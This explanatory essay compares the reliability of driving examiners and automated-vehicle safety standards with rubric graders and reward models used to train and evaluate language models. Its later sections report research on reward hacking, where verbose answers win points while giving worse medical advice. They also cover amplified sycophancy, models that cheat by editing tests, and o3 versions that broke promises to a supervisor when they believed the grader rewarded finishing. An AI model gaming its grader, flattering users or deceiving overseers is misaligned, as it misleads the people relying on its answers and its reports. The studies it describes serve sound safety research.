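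Shah and colleagues also had a language model write rubrics, which cost about two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. For the last three versions of the system, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This is a weak standard, though, since the clinicians' agreement had fallen to between 0.38 and 0.43.

Different AI models also write different rubrics. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), AI evaluators' scores correlated at about 0.59 when they used identical rubrics, but at only 0.22 to 0.25 when each wrote its own. Even one model can write very different rubrics on different attempts. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), one model used the same instructions to write three rubrics for each programming task. Scores for the same code had a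 standard deviation of 0.081 between rubrics, compared with 0.020 when a judge scored it repeatedly with one rubric.

The same calculation we used for examiners and routes gives a total standard deviation of about 0.084 for a single judgment with a single rubric. Averaging 25 judgments with the same rubric only reduces this to about 0.081, while averaging one judgment from each of four rubrics reduces it to 0.042. Developers who want more reliable scores should therefore usually add more rubrics before they collect more judgments with each one.

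### Rubrics as rewards

Developers also use rubrics in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that score highly. A judge that applies a rubric replaces the reward model.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared rubrics with plain ratings. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In some runs, the judge simply rated each response from 1 to 10. In others, it read a rubric for the conversation first and then gave its rating. Some runs also used a reference answer, which the judge saw in the runs with plain ratings and the rubric's author saw in the runs with rubrics. The trained models then got these scores on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations:

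| Judge's method | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped in both cases, but only about half as much when a reference answer was available. AI wrote the rubrics in the table. Training with physicians' rubrics instead gave 34.8%, which was no better.

Training with rubrics has an advantage on HealthBench because HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics. But in a separate experiment on science, this training also led to somewhat better results on a multiple-choice test, which was scored without rubrics.

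The plain ratings came from an AI judge, so this wasn't a test against human preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does compare checklists with reward models trained on preferences. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the models trained with checklists were better at following instructions. It also notes that comparisons in expert fields have been limited because researchers lacked rubric scores and preferences from the same experts on the same tasks.

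In the checklist experiments, some models learned to write an overview of the response the user had asked for instead of the response itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy the checklist.

### Scoring higher while answering worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a clear case of this problem in medicine. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rubric rewards and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The scores moved in opposite directions even though physicians had helped write both sets of criteria and the same AI judge marked both.

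The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the response shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

The main cause seems to be that the score is a sum of points, so a model can make up for a missing decision with easy extras, as Response A did. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length alone doesn't explain the problem, because cutting the trained model's answers by 42% didn't improve their score on the consensus criteria.

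The British driving test avoids this problem by failing any candidate who commits a serious fault, such as driving through a red light, however well they drive otherwise. The researchers tried something similar by grouping related criteria and giving a response a group's points only if it met all of them. They also added conditions that cancel a group's points, such as delaying urgent care. Training with these rubrics gave a score of 36.8 on the consensus criteria, up from 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

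*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two causes of such failures, which match the two kinds of reliability. The first is a judge that applies the rubric badly. The researchers trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, at each stage, had three stronger models check the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as newly met. The stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments at the start of training and 65% later. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

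The second cause is the rubric. Even when the better judge was used in training, the three stronger models reversed their verdict depending on whether they used the rubric. They preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of medical prompts with the rubric, but the original model's answers for 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for accuracy or leaving things out.

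Neither study had clinicians compare the answers before and after training, and AI judges without a rubric aren't a reliable substitute. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges preferred the untrained model in medicine but disagreed in science, where one preferred it in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Both strongly preferred the trained model for creative and other writing, so rubric rewards don't always make answers worse.

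### Lessons from fixed-point road tests

Narrow criteria seem to make scoring of AI responses more consistent, as they may have done for California's redesigned road test. *RubricsTree* (2026) split broad principles for judging health advice into yes-or-no criteria, and agreement between its automated grader and a panel of experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) had two actors play the same patient in ten scenarios, and scores on case-specific criteria were more repeatable than several of the broader ratings.

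Rubrics also have a similar drawback to California's driving test, because mistakes outside the scored items don't affect the result. On the driving test, a missed shoulder check didn't count if it happened during an unscored lane change. If Response A also recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, it would still score 60%, because no criterion mentions paracetamol.

Farrow and colleagues took AI answers to medical questions and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason to avoid a drug. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

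On HealthBench and two other benchmarks, altering an answer to introduce an error most often left its score unchanged. HealthBench did best, but even there the original answer outscored the altered one only about 20 percentage points more often than the reverse. On HealthBench Professional, which has short rubrics, the scores were barely better than chance at telling the two apart. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected worst, although the reviewers strongly agreed that dose errors mattered.

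California's driving test partly makes up for its narrow focus with a list of dangerous errors that disqualify a driver anywhere on the route. A rubric could also include a general criterion against dangerous advice, but Farrow and colleagues found that general criteria were worse at detecting the inserted errors than criteria written for each question. A grader can apply a general criterion about doses only if it already knows the right dose, whereas a driving examiner can usually recognise a dangerous manoeuvre when it happens.

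They also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors in a sample where the rubric had given both versions the same score. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

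## Human judgments of driving as a standard for automated vehicles

Self-driving cars are AI systems that perform a task driving examiners already judge, so regulators and developers can borrow the examiners' methods. They can also compare the results with crash records. It is much harder to check a chatbot's medical advice against what happens to patients.

### "Careful and competent" drivers in British law

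Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. In deciding what is safe, the transport secretary must consider a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. This standard is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the government's page on *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

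The statement is still a draft, which the Department for Transport published in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Official guidance for the emergency services, *Interacting with self driving vehicles first responders*, gives late 2027 as the date for full implementation.

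The Act would allow a higher standard, but the draft requires only that self-driving vehicles match careful and competent drivers. The department argues that this is already better than average, since the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. The draft's ten principles, which include responding to hazards early, behaving predictably and adapting to the weather, contain no numbers. Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against this because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results soon, and because nobody can count a vehicle's crashes before authorising it.

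DVSA, the agency that runs the road test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency on a list of competencies for judging how self-driving vehicles behave, adapted from the framework its examiners use for human drivers. The agencies intend to use the list first for pilot schemes without a safety driver, and expect it to help with full authorisation later. The consultation gives no figures on how closely examiners agree when they apply the list to a vehicle.

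The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more specifically, as someone who drives well enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner. This is clearer, but it replaces one expert judgment with another, because someone still has to decide who qualifies.

The department believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will be as safe as those drivers. For human drivers, the evidence for this kind of inference is modest, since candidates who do worse on the road test usually have only slightly more crashes. The link could be stronger for self-driving cars because they run the same software whether or not an examiner is in the car, while a learner who drives carefully during the test may speed the next day.

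Passing a driving test could be weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. An examiner who sees a person handle one roundabout well can reasonably expect them to manage the next. Software might handle a thousand ordinary roundabouts and then fail at one where roadworks have moved the lanes, and a forty-minute drive would rarely reveal this.

### Waymo's rated trajectories

Developers also use human judgments of driving to compare models. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo for models that plan a path directly from camera images. The dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. Waymo's researchers estimate that such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving.

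For each situation, a rater finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. Software generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds and narrows them down to about a dozen. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be good, and scores each from 0 to 10. Raters start each path at 10 points and take off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can take off more when a path has several problems.

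These deductions are mild compared with the British road test, where one serious fault fails the candidate. A path whose only problem is a near miss scores 8, the same as a safe path with unnecessary braking and slow progress. The raters also have an advantage over examiners, because they can watch the rest of the recording to see what the other road users did next. But those road users were reacting to the path the car actually took, and might have reacted differently to another.

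The dataset's metric, the Rater Feedback Score, then grades a model by how close its planned path is to the rated ones. For each rated path, the model gets

*s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

where *s* is the rater's score and *d* is how far the model's path is from the rated path, as a multiple of the allowed distance. At 11 metres per second (25 mph) or more, the allowed distance after three seconds is 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind. After five seconds, it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. Whichever direction gives the larger *d* counts. At low speeds, the limits shrink to as little as half.

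Suppose the best path has a score of 10, and the path a model plans for a fast-moving car is 1.2 metres to the side of that path after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The model gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3, at three seconds and the full 10 at five, for an average of 8.2. If another rated path would give a higher score at either point, the model gets that score there instead. Any final score below 4 is raised to 4.

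A path close to a good one isn't necessarily good. If the best path passes a cyclist with 0.9 metres to spare, a path that hits the cyclist could still score 10. A sensible path that isn't near any of the three rated ones gets a 4, the same score as a path that turns the wrong way.

Xu and colleagues call the people who scored the paths "expert labelers" in one place and "trained human raters" in another. They don't describe the raters' qualifications or say how closely any two raters agreed, so we can't tell whether the raters were experts in the way driving examiners are.

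This makes small differences between models hard to interpret. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the ten best published methods that have a score on the hidden test, including two that scored 7.84 and 7.856. Raters' random errors should matter little over 1,505 test recordings, but a shared preference, such as one for brisk driving, would favor models that drive that way.

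Xu and colleagues checked the metric by giving a model more relevant training, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. The model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39, as they expected. This is some evidence that better models score higher on the metric, but they did not test whether models with higher scores have fewer collisions. No car drove the planned paths in traffic or in a simulator.

### A modelled reference driver

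Another approach is to compare the car with a mathematical model of a good driver, such as Waymo's NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). Engineers can recreate a dangerous situation in simulation and check whether the model driver and the self-driving system would each have avoided the collision. The British consultation suggests that, under some definitions, an ideal driver of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one.

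People have to choose the settings of a reference driver, even though it avoids disagreement between raters by giving the same answer every time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car going at 30 mph, and the reference driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of one second, the reference driver stops about 4 metres short of the pedestrian. With a reaction time of a second and a half, it hits the pedestrian at about 14 mph. The choice of reaction time therefore determines whether a self-driving car that hits the pedestrian has fallen below the standard.

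A model that starts with the driver already looking at the conflict also leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. A good driver might have slowed down before the pedestrian appeared because a school was nearby or a parked van blocked the view. Examiners can give credit for slowing down early, which a simulation that begins when the pedestrian steps out doesn't capture.

### Counting crashes

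The most direct check is to count crashes per mile and compare them with human drivers' crashes on similar roads. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crash rates with those of all human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*, using about 50 million of those miles from 2021 to 2024.

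| Source and type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo, any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo, any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, any injury | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68% to 89% |

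The crash counts in Waymo's rows are calculated from the reductions it publishes. The intervals in those rows account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles of driving.

Some of the reduction may come from how the crashes were counted. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Nearly half of the 64 crashes in the independent study involved an empty Waymo car. Empty cars can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

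Even a crash count can depend on human judgment. During the years the independent study covers, companies had to report minor scrapes that most people wouldn't report to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read a description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. The three accepted a judgment when at least two of them agreed, and discussed the remaining cases. Of 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars, they judged 25 reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable.

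They counted the first 64. Waymo's crash rate would have been 88% below the human rate if they had counted only the 25 clear cases, and 83% above it if they had counted all 372. Counting all of them would be unfair to Waymo, but the borderline cases matter too. The researchers' judgments fit with what the police did. Across all the companies in the study, the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the incidents the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest.

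These studies compare Waymo with average drivers, while British law refers to careful and competent ones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars have 18% as many injury crashes as the average driver. Careful drivers could outperform them, but only if careful driving prevented over four-fifths of the average driver's injury crashes, including those that other drivers cause. The figures also come from American cities, while the British draft asks for comparisons with British drivers in similar places.

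Most other companies don't publish enough mileage data for this kind of study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the US government. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but a company could have an excellent mix of crash types even if its vehicles crash too often.

### Why a fleet is easier to check than a learner

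At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once every 27 years. A new driver's first-year record is therefore almost no evidence of how safe they are. Waymo's fleet has driven as far as that person would in 27,000 years, and its cars all run versions of the same system. If an examiner's judgment of the system conflicted with its crash record, the crash record would usually be the better guide to its safety so far.

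Rare outcomes are still hard to compare. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles at the rate found in the independent study, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths meaningfully.

### Where judgment is still needed

A new system has no crash record. To show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Someone has to decide whether to allow that driving before this evidence exists. Waymo bases the decision on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and later uses the crash record to check whether its process works.

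Tests off the public road can rule out very bad systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. The system showed only 6 of 14 behavioral competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The behavioral test and the crash rate led to the same conclusion, but a system this bad is easy to identify. It would be more useful to know whether the behavioral test can distinguish a system slightly safer than people from one slightly more dangerous.

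A software update makes the old crash record less relevant. Waymo combines crashes from all its versions because splitting them up would leave too few to analyse. If an update made injury crashes 50% more common, Waymo would need about 43 million miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if it knew the old rate exactly. By then, the update would have caused about 14 extra injury crashes. Waymo therefore evaluates each version before releasing it.

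Bad driving also often causes no crash. A robotaxi might block an ambulance or frighten someone on a crossing without touching anyone. TechSpot (2026) reported a recall of almost 3,900 Waymo robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo's crash comparison couldn't have revealed that problem because it covers only surface streets. Crash counts don't show who was at fault, either. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars in 13 of the 64 crashes in the independent study, and someone has to look at each case to judge whether the Waymo car braked for no good reason.

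In many ordinary cars, the driver and the software share the driving, and examiners have to judge how well the driver supervises the software. Kharkwal (2023), in *Introducing ADAS Evaluation into a Driving Exam*, developed a scoring matrix for this with the Dutch licensing organisation. It covers whether the driver monitors the assistance systems, takes back control smoothly and avoids distraction. Kharkwal refined the matrix through mock tests and interviews with examiners, but left testing its reliability to later research. Examiners could find supervision harder to score than ordinary driving, because an attentive driver and a daydreaming one may look much the same while the software keeps the car in its lane.

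## What rater error does to training and evaluation

Developers who treat raters' scores as ground truth assume that each case has a right answer and that raters usually find it. They also assume that raters' errors are independent, so that averaging removes them. If they train on the scores, they further assume that the system won't learn to seek out the cases where raters are wrong.

### Whether a right answer exists and raters find it

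A stated drug dose is either safe or not, but a business proposal may not have a correct score for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that there may be no single stable standard for such judgments.

A reward model can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model must give each response a single score, so its best fit is to score all three equally, as if the raters saw no difference between them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the model's assumptions.

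Pairwise choices also can't show whether raters have different standards. If half of all labels favor a warm response over one with a clear disclaimer, every rater may have been undecided, or half may firmly want warmth and the other half the disclaimer. The same paper cites a result that developers need rankings of at least three responses to tell such groups apart.

Developers can choose a standard, as DVSA did for driving faults. There is then usually a right answer to whether a response meets it, even if people disagree about whether the standard is good.

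Even where a right answer exists, experts may not know it. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Judging a chatbot's reply is a different task, and a psychiatrist may know what helps suicidal people without being able to predict who will attempt suicide. But a psychiatrist's qualifications aren't enough to show that their ratings match how patients fare.

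Developers can reply that individual raters don't need to be very accurate. If each rater is right more often than wrong and they make different mistakes, a group of them can be much more accurate than any one rater.

### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of yes-or-no judgments, about as often as the Norwegian examiners did. Suppose also that every question has a right answer, that each rater has the same chance *p* of finding it on every question, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

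p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p = 0.84. (The equation also allows 0.16, but that would mean the raters are usually wrong.) So two raters who disagree on more than a quarter of cases could each be right 84% of the time.

A perfect model would then match one rater's answers only 84% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would match 77% of them, so a real difference of ten percentage points would look like seven. A model that matched the rater much more than 84% of the time would have to be reproducing some of the rater's mistakes, unless one of the assumptions were false.

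A majority of three such raters would be right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%. This is the strongest case for using a panel's verdicts as ground truth, but it depends heavily on how the errors arise. In every row of this table, two raters agree 73% of the time:

| How errors arise | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of a very large panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
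| Independently, with all questions equally hard | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| Everyone makes the same mistake on 10% of questions, and other errors are independent | 73% | 82% | 90% |
| Everyone makes the same mistake on 20% of questions, and other errors are independent | 63% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone guesses on 54% of questions and knows the rest | 73% | 73% | 73% |

A developer who knows only that raters agree 73% of the time can't tell which row applies. If raters share mistakes on 20% of questions, a perfect model would match a very large panel's verdicts 80% of the time. A model that copied the panel's mistakes would match every verdict, so a benchmark built on those verdicts would rank it above the perfect model.

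Partly shared errors also limit how much a larger panel helps. If the errors of any two raters correlate at *c*, then *n* raters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred raters are worth 4.8 independent raters, and no number of raters is worth more than five.

Raters may share errors because they work under the same conditions, as well as because they had the same training. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained stress may begin to prefer different responses, such as those with more intense emotional validation. Averaging wouldn't remove this change if the whole workforce were under the same stress. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but it is so far untested, and there is little direct public evidence about the strain on people who rank chatbot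 responses.

### How wrong labels change a reward model

Reward models turn the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that raters prefer one of them, using the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Conversely, if raters prefer A to B with probability *P*, A's score minus B's is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose A is better than B, and a share *f* of labels flip at random because raters click the wrong button or stop paying attention. The share of labels that favor A becomes

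(1 − f) × P + f × (1 − P)

and the reward model learns a smaller gap. Now suppose that instead of making random slips, all raters like longer responses, and that B's extra length is worth 1.5 points to them. With many labels for each pair, the reward model would learn these gaps:

| True gap in A's favor | Labels for A without errors | Learned gap, 20% random flips | Learned gap, shared liking for length |
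|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.30 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.57 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.36 | 3.5 |

Random flips shrink the learned reward gap between A and B. The gap can't exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, however much better A is, but A always scores higher. Raters' preference for length makes B score higher in the first two rows, and with more labels the reward model would only learn this wrong order more reliably.

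Raters can also make more errors when responses are closer in quality. In a simulation for *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality. Raters who chose correctly 90% of the time for a given pair then do so only 75% of the time. This also flattens the reward, but it doesn't change the order of the responses.

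A flatter reward still makes small differences in quality harder to detect when labels are limited. For two nearly equal responses, randomly flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the margin by which raters prefer the better one to 60% of its original size, while the sampling error stays the same. Developers then need 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels to detect the preference.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) simulated random and systematic rater error. It represented preferences as a vector of how much raters value each feature of a response, and measured the angle between the true and learned vectors. Standard training was off by about 9 degrees with correct labels, 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random, and 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to true quality. The features in the last case also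 had a more skewed distribution, but this can't explain much of the difference, because with correct labels the angle was almost the same under both distributions. Random flips increased the angle because the number of labels was limited.

They also trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons, with some of the labels flipped at random. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. To evaluate the result, they used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained the same way on unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. So with a fixed amount of data, random errors can make the trained model noticeably worse, even though in theory they leave the order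 of responses unchanged.

### Choosing the highest score

Errors also distort comparisons between finished models. Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.60, as California's old road test did when both the examiner and the route changed. If the models' true scores follow a bell curve, and the errors do too, are equally large for every model and have nothing to do with quality, our best estimate of a model's true score is

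average + 0.60 × (measured score − average)

If the average score is 70, a model that scores 80 probably has a true score of about 76, and one that scores 70 probably has a true score of 70. A measured lead of 10 points therefore means an expected true lead of 6. If measured scores have a standard deviation of 10, there is a 19% chance that the higher-scoring model is actually worse. This calculation treats the two models as random draws from one population, so a developer with other evidence that one of them is better should use that too.

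The gap between a model's score and its true quality grows when developers pick the best of many candidates. The highest of 100 such scores is typically about 25 points above average, but the model that earned it is really only about 15 points above. The score overstates the model's lead because a candidate usually needs luck as well as quality to come first. Rating the winner again and using only the new scores would remove most of this exaggeration.

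The winner in this example is still much better than average. Selecting on a score with purely random errors gives disappointing results, but not harmful ones. Selection starts to do harm when the errors favor particular behavior.

### When optimization finds the errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a judge's score into three parts:

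score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking, in this account, is what happens when training increases the bias part while true quality stagnates or falls.

Rater bias does no harm if it is the same for every response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a score that is always wrong by the same amount. Such a score still ranks responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response can't systematically make things worse. Bias matters when it grows with something the system can change.

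Suppose a response of *L* hundred words has a true quality of 4L − L², and raters add two points for every hundred words:

| Length | True quality | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 5 |
| 200 words | 4 | 8 |
| 300 words | 3 | 9 |
| 400 words | 0 | 8 |

If a system starts with 100-word responses and learns to raise its score, its responses improve until they reach 200 words. They then get worse until they reach 300, although the score keeps rising. If raters had instead added two points to every response regardless of length, the system would have stopped lengthening its responses at 200 words.

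Random errors in labels can cause a similar problem. Two raters may make different mistakes about the same response, but a reward model trained on their labels gives that response the same score every time. Any noise it fits in a limited set of labels becomes a fixed error that a language model can learn to exploit.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized responses against those smaller models. As the responses were optimized, the gold score first rose with the square root of their distance from the original model's responses, then fell.

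Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality between responses, *K* measures how far optimization has moved the model, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given request. When *K* is larger than log(p × M), further optimization can't raise this limit because the comparisons don't contain enough information, and the developer risks optimizing for the reward model's mistakes. Picking the best of 8,192 responses gives a *K* of about 8, so the developer would need about 3,000 relevant comparisons.

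More labels help, but slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log(M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested their prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that it very closely fitted the best gain they could reach. The fit was slightly worse when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. This is some reassurance about random errors, but the noise in their experiment was independent and mostly affected close pairs. The labels also came from a reward model, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people share a bias.

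True quality doesn't always rise and then fall. Depending on the conditions, it can also improve steadily, decline at once, or decline before it improves, according to a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 graded responses, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of correctness stayed near zero. The researchers had designed the reward to be flawed, so the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

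### A small preference for agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, shows how a modest bias shared by raters can grow. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the usual form of training, which maximizes reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original model's probability of each response by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to one. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

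Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose a response that agrees with the user's mistake over an otherwise equal one that corrects it. The Bradley–Terry formula gives agreement an extra reward of 0.41, and each unit of β, the strength of optimization, multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. With the same rater bias, a model that originally agreed with 10% of mistakes would agree with 14% when β is 1, 46% when β is 5, and 86% when β is 10.

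Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a bias by adding a user's wrong suggestion or an unfounded challenge to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

The researchers then had another model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others. The best reply to the worry that systems will exploit raters' errors is that optimization also amplifies what raters get right, and here the reward favored the correction on most questions. But Shapira and colleagues prove that when optimization is strong, a few agreeing responses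 with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

### Models that aim to please the grader

The language models in these examples might have learned only that certain kinds of responses score well. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing it. It would behave exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards the right behavior.

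In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is acting on what its grader rewards or on what its developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training, and further trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

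Each copy then had to do a coding task that it could finish only by breaking its promise to a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. It already broke its promise often before it learned from the documents, so the larger change was that it became honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model valued its promises.

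The gap between the two copies was again small for the early version and large for the late one on another task, which tested whether the model would falsify a report. In 14 coding tests, including the one with the promise, the researchers also changed what the model believed about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or European law. Behavior changed much less over training when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and leadership. That makes it less likely that later versions just remembered the documents better.

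Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On simple Python tasks, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the style of an ordinary gpt-oss-120b model by 33 percentage points on average, and that of the cheating version by 86. The shift was 2 points for the ordinary Kimi K2.5 and 15 for its cheating version.

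The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, using versions of o3 that had no safety training. The grader in the documents was also a program. Models may learn to please human raters in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Where the comparison with drivers fails

AI systems are easier to test repeatedly than drivers. An examiner sees one drive of about forty minutes, and the learner may be nervous or tired. Developers can give a model thousands of tasks, repeat each one, and know that the same version is answering. If one test has a reliability of 0.60, the average of 20 similar tests with independent errors has a reliability of 0.97. Giving every learner 20 road tests would be impractical, but running 20 tests on a model is cheap, at least when a program can do the grading.

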